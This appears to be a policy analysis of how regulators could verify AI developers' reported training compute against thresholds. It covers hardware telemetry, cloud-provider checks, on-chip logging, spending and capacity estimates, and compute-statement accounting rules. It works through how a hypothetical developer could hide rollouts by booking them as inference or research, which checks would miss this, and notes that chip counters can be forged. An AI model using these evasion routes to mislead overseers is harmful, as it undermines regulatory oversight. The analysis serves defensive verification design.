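Averaging over half a second preserves 64% of a swing that repeats once a second, while averaging over a full second removes it. In the simulations, detection was 94% with half-second averages and 32% with one-second averages. The meter also had to take at least two readings per second. An ordinary electricity meter that averages over several minutes would miss the swing.

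The method detects a regular schedule rather than training itself. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk evaluation, or a group of servers that only processes prompts, could follow a similar schedule. A correct "evaluation" label could therefore look false.

To apply a compute threshold, inspectors need to know how many operations went into a particular model. The rhythm in hardware measurements can indicate training, but inspectors already know that an AI developer trains models in its data centers. The rhythm doesn't reveal how many operations were used or which model they went into.

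### Reinforcement learning and real labels remain untested

None of the four studies included reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp tested three forms of fine-tuning, and Kimpson fine-tuned one small model. Rahman and Tajdari tested a wider range of workloads, including training runs for models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they list inference servers with many users among the workloads they left out. The simulated data center ran synchronized training and fine-tuning.

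The studies also didn't check labels that a company had given its own jobs. Kimpson came closest by comparing measurements with a declaration, but he ran all the work himself and knew what it was. A more relevant test would be to take several months of jobs from a working cluster, trace each job's purpose through file records, and count how often the hardware measurements showed that a label was wrong.

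### Checks by cloud providers

Many developers rent chips from companies whose records customers can't easily alter. Heim and colleagues propose that a provider first identify which of its hardware setups are large enough for frontier training. It would then run known jobs on them to learn what measurements each kind of job produces, ask large customers to declare what they are running, and compare the declarations with its measurements. It would investigate if the result was unclear.

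According to a 2024 assessment, compute providers could probably recognize large-scale pretraining and inference. Identifying finer details, such as which data a job used, would require access to the customer's code or data, which providers don't normally inspect. Even a provider that can't classify a job can calculate an upper limit on its compute from the number of chips, their speed and the hours rented.

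Heim and colleagues were cautious about the published accuracy figures. Researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and real customers' work varies more. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Erben and colleagues considered the same approach for the EU. Its main advantage is that the regulator wouldn't have to rely on the developer's own report. But about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need other countries' cooperation or the power to enforce its law abroad. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their providers for the data and submit it as proof of compliance.

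Both studies note that this check is much less useful when the provider and the developer are the same company, as with Google, because the company would be checking its own figures. Heim and colleagues extend the concern to close partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, where they see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They recommend more outside scrutiny and suggest a whistleblower scheme. The concern is reasonable, since a provider that owns part of a developer gains when the developer avoids costly duties, but it isn't evidence that any of these companies has filed a false report.

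### Logging on the chip

If no independent company runs the data center, the chips could log their own activity. Yonadav Shavit proposed such a system in 2023. As Erben and colleagues summarize it, regulators would regularly inspect the logs, and authorities would track chips through the supply chain to know which ones to inspect.

This is still a design, and Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the necessary technology was not yet available. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues note that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging, and that someone with enough control over the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on such counters, so it would need tamper-resistant hardware before an inspector could use it on a developer's own machines.

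*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends collecting the measurements inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read or change. Monfared and colleagues object that attackers have repeatedly broken enclaves. They tested an alternative in which an inspector sends a GPU a calculation and times the answer. A slow answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else but doesn't show what.

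Another proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would have hardware issue a receipt for each workload. The operator could then show that the receipts add up to the data center's full capacity, with none left for an undeclared training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this framework as still at an early design stage.

### Why rollouts pass the test

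Rollouts run on the same software as a product and involve no weight updates, so a perfect classifier would correctly label them as inference.

Perfect measurements would confirm the "inference" label on the invented developer's rollouts and leave its reported total just below the American threshold. They would also make the false total more convincing, because an inspector could truthfully say that the hardware data matched the developer's records.

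Hardware measurements are better at exposing some false labels than others:

| Work | False label | What the hardware would show |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining or weight updates | Inference | Training, which exposes the label |
| Fine-tuning | Evaluation | Training, which exposes the label |
| First part of a model's pretraining | Research | Training, which is also what many experiments look like |
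| Rollouts | Customer inference | Inference, which seems to confirm the label |
| Private synthetic data generation | Customer inference | Inference, which seems to confirm the label |

The last two rows may come to cover more of the compute that goes into a model. For example, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that developers could use reasoning models to write large amounts of pretraining data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

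Some rollouts might still leave a recognizable pattern. If the trainer waits for a whole batch, the servers start together, finish at different times and then sit idle until the new weights arrive. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement and found that rollouts took 49% of the average step, or 58% with longer reasoning. Servers used only for rollouts would therefore be idle for much of each step, at regular intervals. But many developers overlap the steps, and none of the classifier studies looked for the pattern.

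### What would reveal the purpose

Measuring traffic into the servers is a promising way to distinguish training from inference. Suppose a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes, and each batch has 768 rollouts of 10,000 tokens. At eight bytes per token, enough for the token and its probability, the finished batch is only about 61 megabytes. The new weights sent to each copy of the model are more than 1,600 times larger. If the invented developer kept one copy in each of its 5,000 pods, every update would deliver 500 terabytes. Servers for a product rarely load new weights, so repeated deliveries on this scale would be strong evidence that an "inference" cluster was producing rollouts.

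Checking for weight updates wouldn't catch synthetic data generation, because the model that writes the data usually keeps the same weights. An inspector could instead compare how much text the servers generated with how much left the data center. Cloud providers already meter data going in and out. If a cluster labeled "customer inference" generated a huge amount of text but sent almost none outside, somebody inside the company was using it. That use could be innocent, since staff, AI agents and evaluation teams all use models internally. A model's hidden reasoning also stays inside even when a customer gets the final answer. The inspector would have to match the work to customer accounts and find out which later jobs read the stored text.

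Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two further checks. Operators would keep a registry that accounts for most of their chip-hours, and a data center that both sides trust would re-run some of the declared work to confirm it took place. Re-running could help with rollouts. If the developer declares that a job served its released model, that model should give the saved text roughly the same token probabilities as the original run. A clear mismatch would suggest that the servers were running another version, perhaps one still in training. A match would confirm which model wrote the text, but to learn who used it, the inspector would still need a record of where the output went, such as the trainer's input log.

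## Comparing reported training compute with total spending and capacity

An outsider who can't see a developer's logs or chips can still check whether its reported training compute is plausible for a company of its size. Start with the company's total computing capacity and subtract estimates of the capacity that wasn't used for training, such as chips that served customers, ran experiments or sat idle. The result is a rough prediction of training compute to compare with the reported total. Auditors use a similar method, called analytical review, to test company accounts.

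### How auditors use an expected figure

Two standards describe the method. ISA 520 is an international auditing standard, and AS 2305 comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US. In outline, the auditor takes four steps:

1. Build an expectation of the figure from reliable data, preferably from a source independent of the people who prepared the accounts.
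2. Set a tolerance, the largest gap to accept without further work.
3. Compare the expectation with the reported figure.
4. Investigate any gap above the tolerance by asking managers to explain it and checking their answer against other evidence.

For example, if a company has 1,000 employees on fixed salaries of $60,000, an auditor expects a wage bill of $60 million. With a tolerance of $1 million, the auditor would accept a reported $59.5 million but seek an explanation for $52 million. The gap might have an innocent cause, such as 200 people leaving at the end of April, which the auditor can confirm from personnel records.

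AS 2305 warns that this method is unlikely to be enough by itself where the risk of a serious misstatement is high, and that figures are harder to predict when they depend on managers' choices. A developer's managers can move thousands of chips from serving to training whenever they like, so the split between the two is harder to predict than salaries are.

### The same test for compute

For compute, the expectation is:

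**Expected training = total capacity − customer serving − other research − idle time**

The hypothetical developer has 648 million chip-hours, of which its model actually took 120 million, or 18.5%. If the developer books the 40 million chip-hours of rollouts as inference, the model's reported share falls to 12.3%. The table also shows the effect of booking them as research. "Other research" includes the developer's other models.

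| Million chip-hours | True use | Rollouts booked as inference | Rollouts booked as research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 648.0 | 648.0 | 648.0 |
| Customer serving | 200.0 | 240.0 | 200.0 |
| Other research | 263.2 | 263.2 | 303.2 |
| Idle time | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| **Left for the model** | **120.0** | **80.0** | **80.0** |

A reviewer who takes every deduction from the developer's own records will calculate 80 million in both false cases, which matches the reported figure. The test works only if at least one deduction comes from another source. If the reviewer instead estimates customer serving from, say, the number of tokens sold and gets 200 million, the expected figure in the second column rises to 120 million, which is 40 million more than the developer reported.

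That doesn't help in the last column, because the developer's serving figure is already correct. The reviewer would need an independent estimate of how much other research the company did, and no outside quantity corresponds to it, since customers pay for tokens but not for failed experiments. Comparing totals can therefore expose training booked as customer service much more easily than training booked as research. Booking training as research also makes a company's gross margin look better.

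Errors in the deductions matter too. If the reviewer knows the total capacity exactly and the errors in the three deductions are independent, the standard error of the expected figure is:

**√(serving error² + research error² + idle error²)**

If each deduction has a 5% error, the standard error is about 17 million chip-hours. A gap of 40 million would then be 2.4 standard errors, enough to justify an investigation. With 10% errors, the same gap would be 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A reviewer inside the company might get errors down to 5%, but an outsider's would be much larger.

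### What share of research compute goes to final training

A simpler check is to compare the developer's final training with its total spending on R&D compute, and ask whether the ratio looks normal. The best public evidence on what is normal comes from Denain and Wu, who estimated it for three companies in March 2026:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
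| OpenAI | About $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI figure comes from earlier work by Epoch AI. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the models that each released over a year, starting one quarter after the spending period began, and converted their training compute into money:

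**Cost = FLOP / (peak rate × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

The estimate assumes 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Within those ranges alone, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP could cost from about $3.6 million, at the highest utilization and lowest price, to about $17 million, at the lowest utilization and highest price.

To account for uncertainty in their inputs, Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values. Each simulation used one utilization figure and one price for all the models, because they expected market conditions to affect every model alike, so errors in those values don't average out across models. They published no intervals for the three headline shares, but their interval for a variant that excludes MiniMax's video models shows how wide those might be. In that variant, MiniMax's share falls to a median of 12.2%, with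 a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. One of the excluded models, Hailuo 02, made up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training spending and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

Another problem is that their main text and appendix give different utilization ranges for reinforcement learning. The midpoint of the lower range is about a third of the midpoint of the higher one, so the same operations would cost about three times as much at the lower one. If reinforcement learning made up a fifth of a model's FLOP, switching to the lower range would raise the model's estimated cost by about 80%. The effect on these results is probably smaller, since reinforcement learning was a minor part of training for many models of that period.

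The spending totals are also uncertain. Another analysis by Epoch AI puts MiniMax's spending on R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu put it at $141 million for those nine months plus the last quarter of 2024. Unless the two analyses define R&D compute differently, one of the figures must be wrong.

Final runs' share of spending can also differ from their share of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because engineers stop to debug them and leave chips waiting between jobs. Suppose a company spends 10% of its R&D budget on final runs at 35% utilization and the rest on experiments at 15%. The final runs then account for about 21% of the FLOP.

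A low ratio is therefore normal and proves nothing by itself. The invented developer's model took 31% of the chip-hours used for R&D, but its share appears to be 23% if the rollouts are booked as inference and 21% if they are booked as research. Both false figures are closer to the published range than the true one is, so a reviewer looking for unusual ratios would be more suspicious of the honest filing.

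Outsiders can't easily break down the rest of the R&D budget. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that laboratories publish how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that the company estimated safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20, and AI-driven research about 12%. A reviewer couldn't subtract either figure from the R&D total to find the compute used for final training, because an AI agent can lead work on a final run and safety training can be part of one.

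### What one quarter of Anthropic's spending could buy

The largest recent disclosure of compute spending is in Anthropic's application to list its shares. The company added results for the third quarter of 2026 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its compute and infrastructure costs that quarter were $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). The quarterly figures are unaudited.

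At an illustrative $3 per H100-hour, $9.9 billion buys 3.3 billion chip-hours. At 30% utilization, the FLOP would be:

**3.3 × 10^9 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.30 ≈ 3.5 × 10^27**

A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 3% of that and cost about $280 million. The hypothetical developer's missing rollouts, at 7 × 10^24 FLOP, would be 0.2%, which is too small for any reviewer to find by looking at the total bill.

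The price is the weakest part of the calculation. About half the bill, $5.0 billion, was for short-term commitments. These cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). On the other hand, $3 may be too high for Anthropic's whole fleet. Its bill for the first quarter of 2026 was about $3.4 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. Together, these figures imply a price of about $1.30 per H100-hour. At that price, the third-quarter bill would buy about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would use just over 1% of that compute.

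The filing's split of the bill between R&D and customers doesn't narrow this down much, because it doesn't separate final training from other research. Downing's report suggests that R&D took at least two thirds of the bill in the first half of the year. If it did so again in the third quarter, R&D compute would be about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP at $3 per hour. Applying Denain and Wu's range of 9.6% to 22.6% to that figure gives between 2.3 × 10^26 and 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP for all of Anthropic's final training in the quarter, enough for two to five runs of 10^26 FLOP or a larger number of smaller ones. This estimate assumes that shares from 2024 and 2025 still apply, and that shares of spending are close to shares of FLOP.

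Anthropic's December statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP also appears in the article by Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. "In many cases they used considerably less," he wrote of the models, in a passage quoted in a post by backslashN. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post, pointing out that "most" would still allow the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

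The spending figures are compatible with Kaplan's statement, but they would fit equally well with a company that had trained two models at 2 × 10^26. He gave no totals for named models, so outsiders can't check the models individually.

His remark about public estimates matters more for analytical review. If outside estimates tend to be too high, an honest developer's total will be lower than reviewers expect and will look like underreporting. Reviewers could lower all the estimates to compensate, but the only evidence for how much would come from the companies under review.

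### Estimating capacity from power and money

A reviewer also needs to know how many chips the developer has. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert capacity into a number of chips. A server with H100s needs about 1,275 watts per chip, and networking and other equipment add about 14%. If OpenAI had only H100s, 1.9 GW would run about 1.3 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI estimates the mix of chips from Nvidia's sales and expresses the result in H100 equivalents, based on each chip's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic.

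The result for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100 equivalents. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and typical rental prices:

| End of year | From power (90% interval) | From spending (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

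The two methods agree to within 6% for 2025 and differ by about a third for 2024. That is good agreement for outside estimates, but the intervals are wide even though OpenAI disclosed its power capacity. For the invented developer, an interval as wide as the one for 2025 would run from about 465 million to 812 million chip-hours, and the uncertainty in either direction would be larger than all the chip-hours used for the model.

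The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was $6.8 billion, about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several benign explanations, including cheaper chips, different power efficiency and growth late in the year. The spending figure was fairly accurate, since Anthropic's draft prospectus put the year's compute spending at $7.3 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书透露大量信息* (2026), a Chinese news report.

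Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The last column shows how much of 90 days' capacity a run of 10^26 FLOP would take, assuming that each H100 equivalent performs like an H100 at 30% utilization:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Share taken by 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 2.5% |
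| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 2.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 3.6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 4.4% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 7.0% |

In every row, the uncertainty about the company's capacity is larger than the compute used in the training run. An outsider therefore can't tell from the chip estimate whether any of these companies trained one more or one fewer 10^26 FLOP model.

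Part of the uncertainty is about which computing to include. DeepMind and Meta's laboratory share chips with parent companies that also run advertising systems and, in Google's case, rent chips to customers. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including this would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and at most 50%. A 25% increase would lower training's share of the total by a fifth. Anthropic pays for the equivalent computing itself, so its spending already includes it. Comparing the two companies without adjusting for this would show a difference that reflects only their contracts.

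### Energy use

Metered electricity is better evidence than a rounded capacity figure because it reflects what the machines used over the whole period and the utility keeps its own records. For example, if a developer's job logs cover 300,000 chips but its data centers consumed enough electricity for 400,000, the reviewer should ask about the other 100,000.

Small errors in power figures can correspond to a lot of computing. Epoch AI allows for 50 megawatts of rounding in OpenAI's figures. That much power would run about 34,000 H100s, which provide 74 million chip-hours in 90 days, more than the 40 million used by the invented developer's missing rollouts.

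Total energy use also can't show what the chips were doing. Rollouts use the same electricity whether the developer calls them training or inference. Energy use can reveal a cluster that the developer left out of its records, but not a job it put in the wrong category.

### Estimating customer demand from tokens

An independent estimate of serving is the most useful addition, because it can reveal rollouts booked as inference. The reviewer divides the tokens processed for customers by the number a chip can process in an hour:

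**Serving chip-hours = customer tokens / tokens per chip-hour**

Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed for this comparison. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) lists omissions that include token volumes, revenue and cost per token, and how much of the contracted computing capacity is in use. Strauss and O'Reilly note that US regulators already require oil and gas producers to report volumes, average prices and average production costs under common definitions, and they want the same for tokens. They aim to protect investors, but the figures would also help anyone checking a training total.

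Even with token counts, the reviewer needs a current figure for tokens per chip-hour, which changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Suppose a reviewer applies last year's rate to the invented developer, whose customers really used 200 million chip-hours. The reviewer would estimate about 354 million for serving, which is more than the 240 million that the developer labeled "inference", so the reviewer could not detect the rollouts. Subtracting 354 million along with the other uses gives an expected training figure of about minus 34 million chip-hours, so the reviewer can at least tell that something is wrong with the estimate.

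Analysts can estimate inference spending from revenue instead of token counts. Epoch AI did this for Anthropic's 2025 spending, using reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. That put the cost of serving customers at the remaining 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. But the result depends on how the company books its costs. If Anthropic had booked rollouts as a cost of revenue, its margin would have been lower and the estimated cost of serving customers would have been higher by the same amount. Token counts avoid this problem if they cover only customers' requests.

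The share of compute that goes to R&D varies too much between companies for a reviewer to treat any one ratio as standard. By Epoch AI's figures, R&D accounted for about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, 79% of MiniMax's and 95% of Z.ai's. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and other uses. A company with few customers naturally uses most of its compute for research.

### Comparing a developer with its own past

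Auditors often predict this year's figure from last year's, but a fall in a model's reported share of capacity doesn't by itself show that training compute is missing. The invented developer's share falls from 18.5% to 12.3% because a third of the training compute is left out of the reported figure. An honest developer that used the same 120 million chip-hours after enlarging its cluster by half would show the same fall.

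Growth of that size is common. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, Anthropic's compute costs rose 64% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and 77% from the second to the third. Revenue grew faster than compute costs in the first of those periods, at 144%, and more slowly in the next, at 47%. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

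Changes in contracts can also distort a trend in spending. Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services and record the cost as capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that it now increasingly leases equipment and spreads the cost over several years. Two quarters with the same number of chip-hours can therefore show different expenses. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, which Rijo puts at about $895 billion, are even less suitable for measuring a trend, since they are mostly for chips it will use in the future.

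A reviewer could also compare a model's reported compute with its results, which might avoid the need for spending figures. Kaplan published a chart of the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, a measure of how well they predict text, after OpenAI had published its own. Loss generally falls as pretraining compute rises, so a model with a much lower loss than its reported compute would suggest deserves a closer look. Better algorithms also lower the loss, though, so a reviewer would have to know how much of the improvement came from them. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so this check would miss the compute used for rollouts.

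Trends are more informative if the developer reports chip-hours instead of dollars and breaks them down by activity. If reported inference rose by 40 million chip-hours during the six weeks when a model was in reinforcement learning, while customer traffic stayed level, the reviewer could ask whether the developer had booked training compute as inference. The reviewer would need weekly or monthly figures to see the jump, because a quarterly total would mix it with ordinary growth.

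### How closely two estimates should agree

Reviewers also need a rule for when a gap between two estimates is suspicious. One proposed rule of thumb is that honest estimates of a model's training compute should agree within about a factor of two, and that a gap of more than a factor of ten suggests non-compliance.

The lower figure is reasonable. The hardware and parameter estimates that Erben and colleagues compared differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's capacity differed by a factor of 1.3 at most. Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI changes by a factor of 1.8 depending on whether it is measured by power or spending, and nobody has suggested that either company misreported anything.

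A tenfold gap would be hard to explain as an honest error, but the rule would catch only enormous omissions. A developer that used 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model could report 9.5 × 10^25 without triggering it. The invented developer's totals with and without rollouts differ by a factor of only 1.07, far too little to trigger the rule. The rule also requires at least one estimate that doesn't rely on the developer's own labels.

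A better tolerance would depend on how close the reported total is to a threshold, because the closer it is, the smaller the omission that would matter. The invented developer reports about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so counting just 7 million chip-hours of missing rollouts, about 1% of the cluster's time, would put it over 10^26. No outside estimate is that precise, and perhaps no internal estimate is either. Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing of a company's logs could limit the error in its compute breakdown to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all chip-hours, the error for this developer could be as large as 39 million chip-hours, almost as many as all the rollouts used.

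Now suppose the same developer reported 2 × 10^25 FLOP. To conceal a model above 10^26, it would have to hide another 8 × 10^25. At the utilization of its rollouts, that would take about 450 million chip-hours, or 69% of the cluster. A reviewer with even a rough idea of how many customers the company serves could rule that out. Pretraining uses chips more efficiently, so if the hidden operations were pretraining, they would take only 64 million chip-hours, or 10% of the cluster. A reviewer would find that harder to rule out using spending alone, although hardware measurements could help.

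Spending figures are most useful for companies too small to have crossed a threshold. MiniMax's $141 million of R&D compute would buy about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP at $2.25 per chip-hour and 25% utilization, so even a model trained with the whole year's budget would have been below the American threshold. The total would reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP only near the favorable end of Denain and Wu's assumptions, at $1.50 per chip-hour and 35% utilization. The same budget could easily have paid for a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so a European regulator would still need to see how MiniMax had divided it.

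## Accounting rules that make relabeling visible

A regulator could see how a developer divides its computing if the developer had to account for all of it, not only the part it calls training. In a company's financial accounts, every dollar spent already appears on some line, and the lines have to add up. A compute statement would apply the same rules to chips.

### A statement for the invented developer

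In a compute statement, every chip-hour that a company owned or rented goes into exactly one category:

**Sum of chip-hours in all categories = chips × hours in the period**

The table applies this to the invented developer, whose 300,000 chips provided 648 million chip-hours in 90 days. It splits the 263.2 million hours of other research into five lines, whose numbers are also invented. The synthetic data is for a later model.

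| Million chip-hours | Correct labels | Rollouts booked as serving | Evidence for checking the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 75.0 | 75.0 | Token counts |
| Reinforcement learning, weight updates | 5.0 | 5.0 | Trainer's log |
| Reinforcement learning, rollouts | 40.0 | 0.0 | Trainer's input log |
| Training of other models | 70.0 | 70.0 | Checkpoints |
| Private synthetic data | 18.0 | 18.0 | Stored text and the jobs that read it |
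| Experiments | 135.2 | 135.2 | Experiment tracker |
| Evaluation | 15.0 | 15.0 | Test results |
| Use by staff and AI agents | 25.0 | 25.0 | Internal accounts |
| Customer serving | 200.0 | 240.0 | Tokens sold |
| Idle or out of service | 64.8 | 64.8 | Power draw |
| **Total** | **648.0** | **648.0** | Chip inventory and bills |

Because the total is fixed, the 40 million hours removed from the rollouts line must appear on another line. If the developer left them out of the statement, the total would fall short by the equivalent of about 18,500 chips running for all 90 days, and the inventory should reveal the shortfall.

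How easily a reader would notice the move depends on which line receives the hours. If one line received them all, customer serving would rise by 20%, experiments would rise by 30%, or evaluation would almost quadruple, from 15 million to 55 million hours. If the developer spread them proportionally over every line outside this model's training, each would rise by only 7.6%, which a reader could mistake for ordinary growth.

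An auditor can also detect relabeling from the rollouts line. The weight updates require rollouts, so a statement with 5 million hours of updates and no rollouts would be obviously wrong. The developer could report about 6 million of the 40 million rollout hours and still keep the model below 10^26 FLOP, but rollouts would then be 55% of its reinforcement learning hours instead of 89%. Most published shares are 70% or more, so an auditor would have reason to question the lower figure.

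Each training line also needs a utilization figure and a total in FLOP. Otherwise the developer could book every hour in the correct category and still bring the model's reported compute under the American threshold by understating utilization.

### Rules that keep the lines honest

Reporting all research and development compute on one line would hide any relabeling between rollouts and experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* therefore calls for itemized reports. It allows reasonable estimates, which developers would need for shared chips, but calls for a justification of each exclusion that an auditor can check. For the hypothetical developer, that could mean listing the largest jobs behind the 135.2 million hours of experiments and explaining why none of them counts toward the new model.

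Definitions have to be exact enough for two people to reach the same figure. Erben and colleagues want regulators to average a developer's hardware and parameter estimates, but they recommend the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex. Suppose the two estimates are 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP. The geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold, while the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just below it.

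A job that fits two categories also needs a tiebreaker, and the best one is probably where the output went.

The developer should treat similar jobs alike across models, teams and periods, as US government contractors must do with their costs. The rule is more useful if it also covers the company's financial accounts. Suppose the hypothetical developer pays $2 per chip-hour and books all its serving costs as cost of revenue. If it books the rollouts as research in its accounts but as serving in its compute statement, the accounts will show $400 million of computing for customers and the statement will imply $480 million. An auditor who compared the two would find the $80 million gap, but there would be no gap to find if the developer called the rollouts "experiments" in both places.

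Engineers sometimes choose the wrong label, so the rules have to allow corrections. If the developer logs each change and the reason for it, the statement can include the net amount moved between each pair of categories. A reader who saw that 40 million hours were relabeled from rollouts to serving a week before a filing would know to ask why.

Categories will change too, and a developer that changes them should recalculate its past figures to match. Suppose the invented developer merges rollouts and customer serving into a new "inference" category and reports 290 million hours for the next quarter. Compared with the old serving figure of 200 million, that looks like growth of 45%. With rollouts included, the earlier quarter's figure is 240 million, so the real growth is 21%. The developer should also publish the old categories alongside the new ones for at least one quarter, so that readers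 can still check the rollouts figure during the change.

Finally, the rules have to assign the burden of proof when records are incomplete. A developer gains by keeping poor records if the regulator must prove that a job was training. Making the developer prove that it wasn't gives it a reason to keep good records, but this rule can be too harsh if it covers every unexplained chip-hour. At 35% utilization, 10 million untraced chip-hours, or 1.5% of the invented developer's capacity, would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting them as training by default would put even a small model over the EU's threshold. A fairer rule would apply only to jobs linked to the model, such as by a project or folder shared with one of its known training jobs, or by a checkpoint that both jobs opened.

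### Proposals for common standards

Developers are unlikely to adopt all these rules voluntarily. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of what AI companies disclose, training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, partly because the index added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

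CSET argues for a common standard for reporting compute by comparing compute with money. A company can combine its accounts from several banks because the banks all follow the same conventions. CSET wants cloud providers to report usage in one format so that customers can add up their usage across providers. It also wants top-level line items that outsiders can compare between companies and industries. It suggests that standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE start from the practices that large companies have already developed.

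For training compute, the main benefit of a standard would be a more reliable total. A developer that generates rollouts on one provider's spare chips and updates the weights on another's would have matching records from both. But CSET doesn't propose a definition of training, and a standard based on companies' current practices could keep the labels they already use. Two developers could then follow the standard and still book rollouts under different categories.

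Companies that buy AI services have started on a smaller version of this. FOCUS is a shared format for cloud bills, and SiliconANGLE's *AI token economics drives FOCUS specification updates* (2026) reports changes to it as companies struggle to apply consistent financial controls to token costs. A shared format would help customers compare suppliers, but it would reveal little about a developer that generates rollouts on its own chips, because nobody bills it for those tokens.

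Other proposals would have AI companies report more fully to investors. O'Reilly (2025), in *What Can AI Learn from Accounting?*, argued that standard disclosures about how AI companies operate could do for AI what standard accounts did for securities markets. His model includes both the accounting rules and the institutions around them, such as the SEC and outside auditors.

In November 2026 Strauss and O'Reilly applied the idea to Anthropic's S-1 and called for two sets of facts. The first concerns the cloud companies that fund Anthropic, sell it computing and distribute its models. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the filing doesn't give the amount Anthropic pays each of them. Strauss and O'Reilly think existing SEC rules could largely close this gap. The second is the token and capacity figures that the filing omits.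 Reporting those would need new industry standards, including a common definition of a token.

These figures would help fill in three lines of a compute statement: total capacity, idle time and customer serving. For the invented developer, subtracting the last two from the first leaves 383.2 million hours for all research and training. If the developer booked its rollouts as serving, its reported computing cost per token would be 20% too high, which investors would notice if they had a reliable figure to compare it with. But the proposal would not divide the 383.2 million hours between final training and experiments, so rollouts booked as research would stay hidden.

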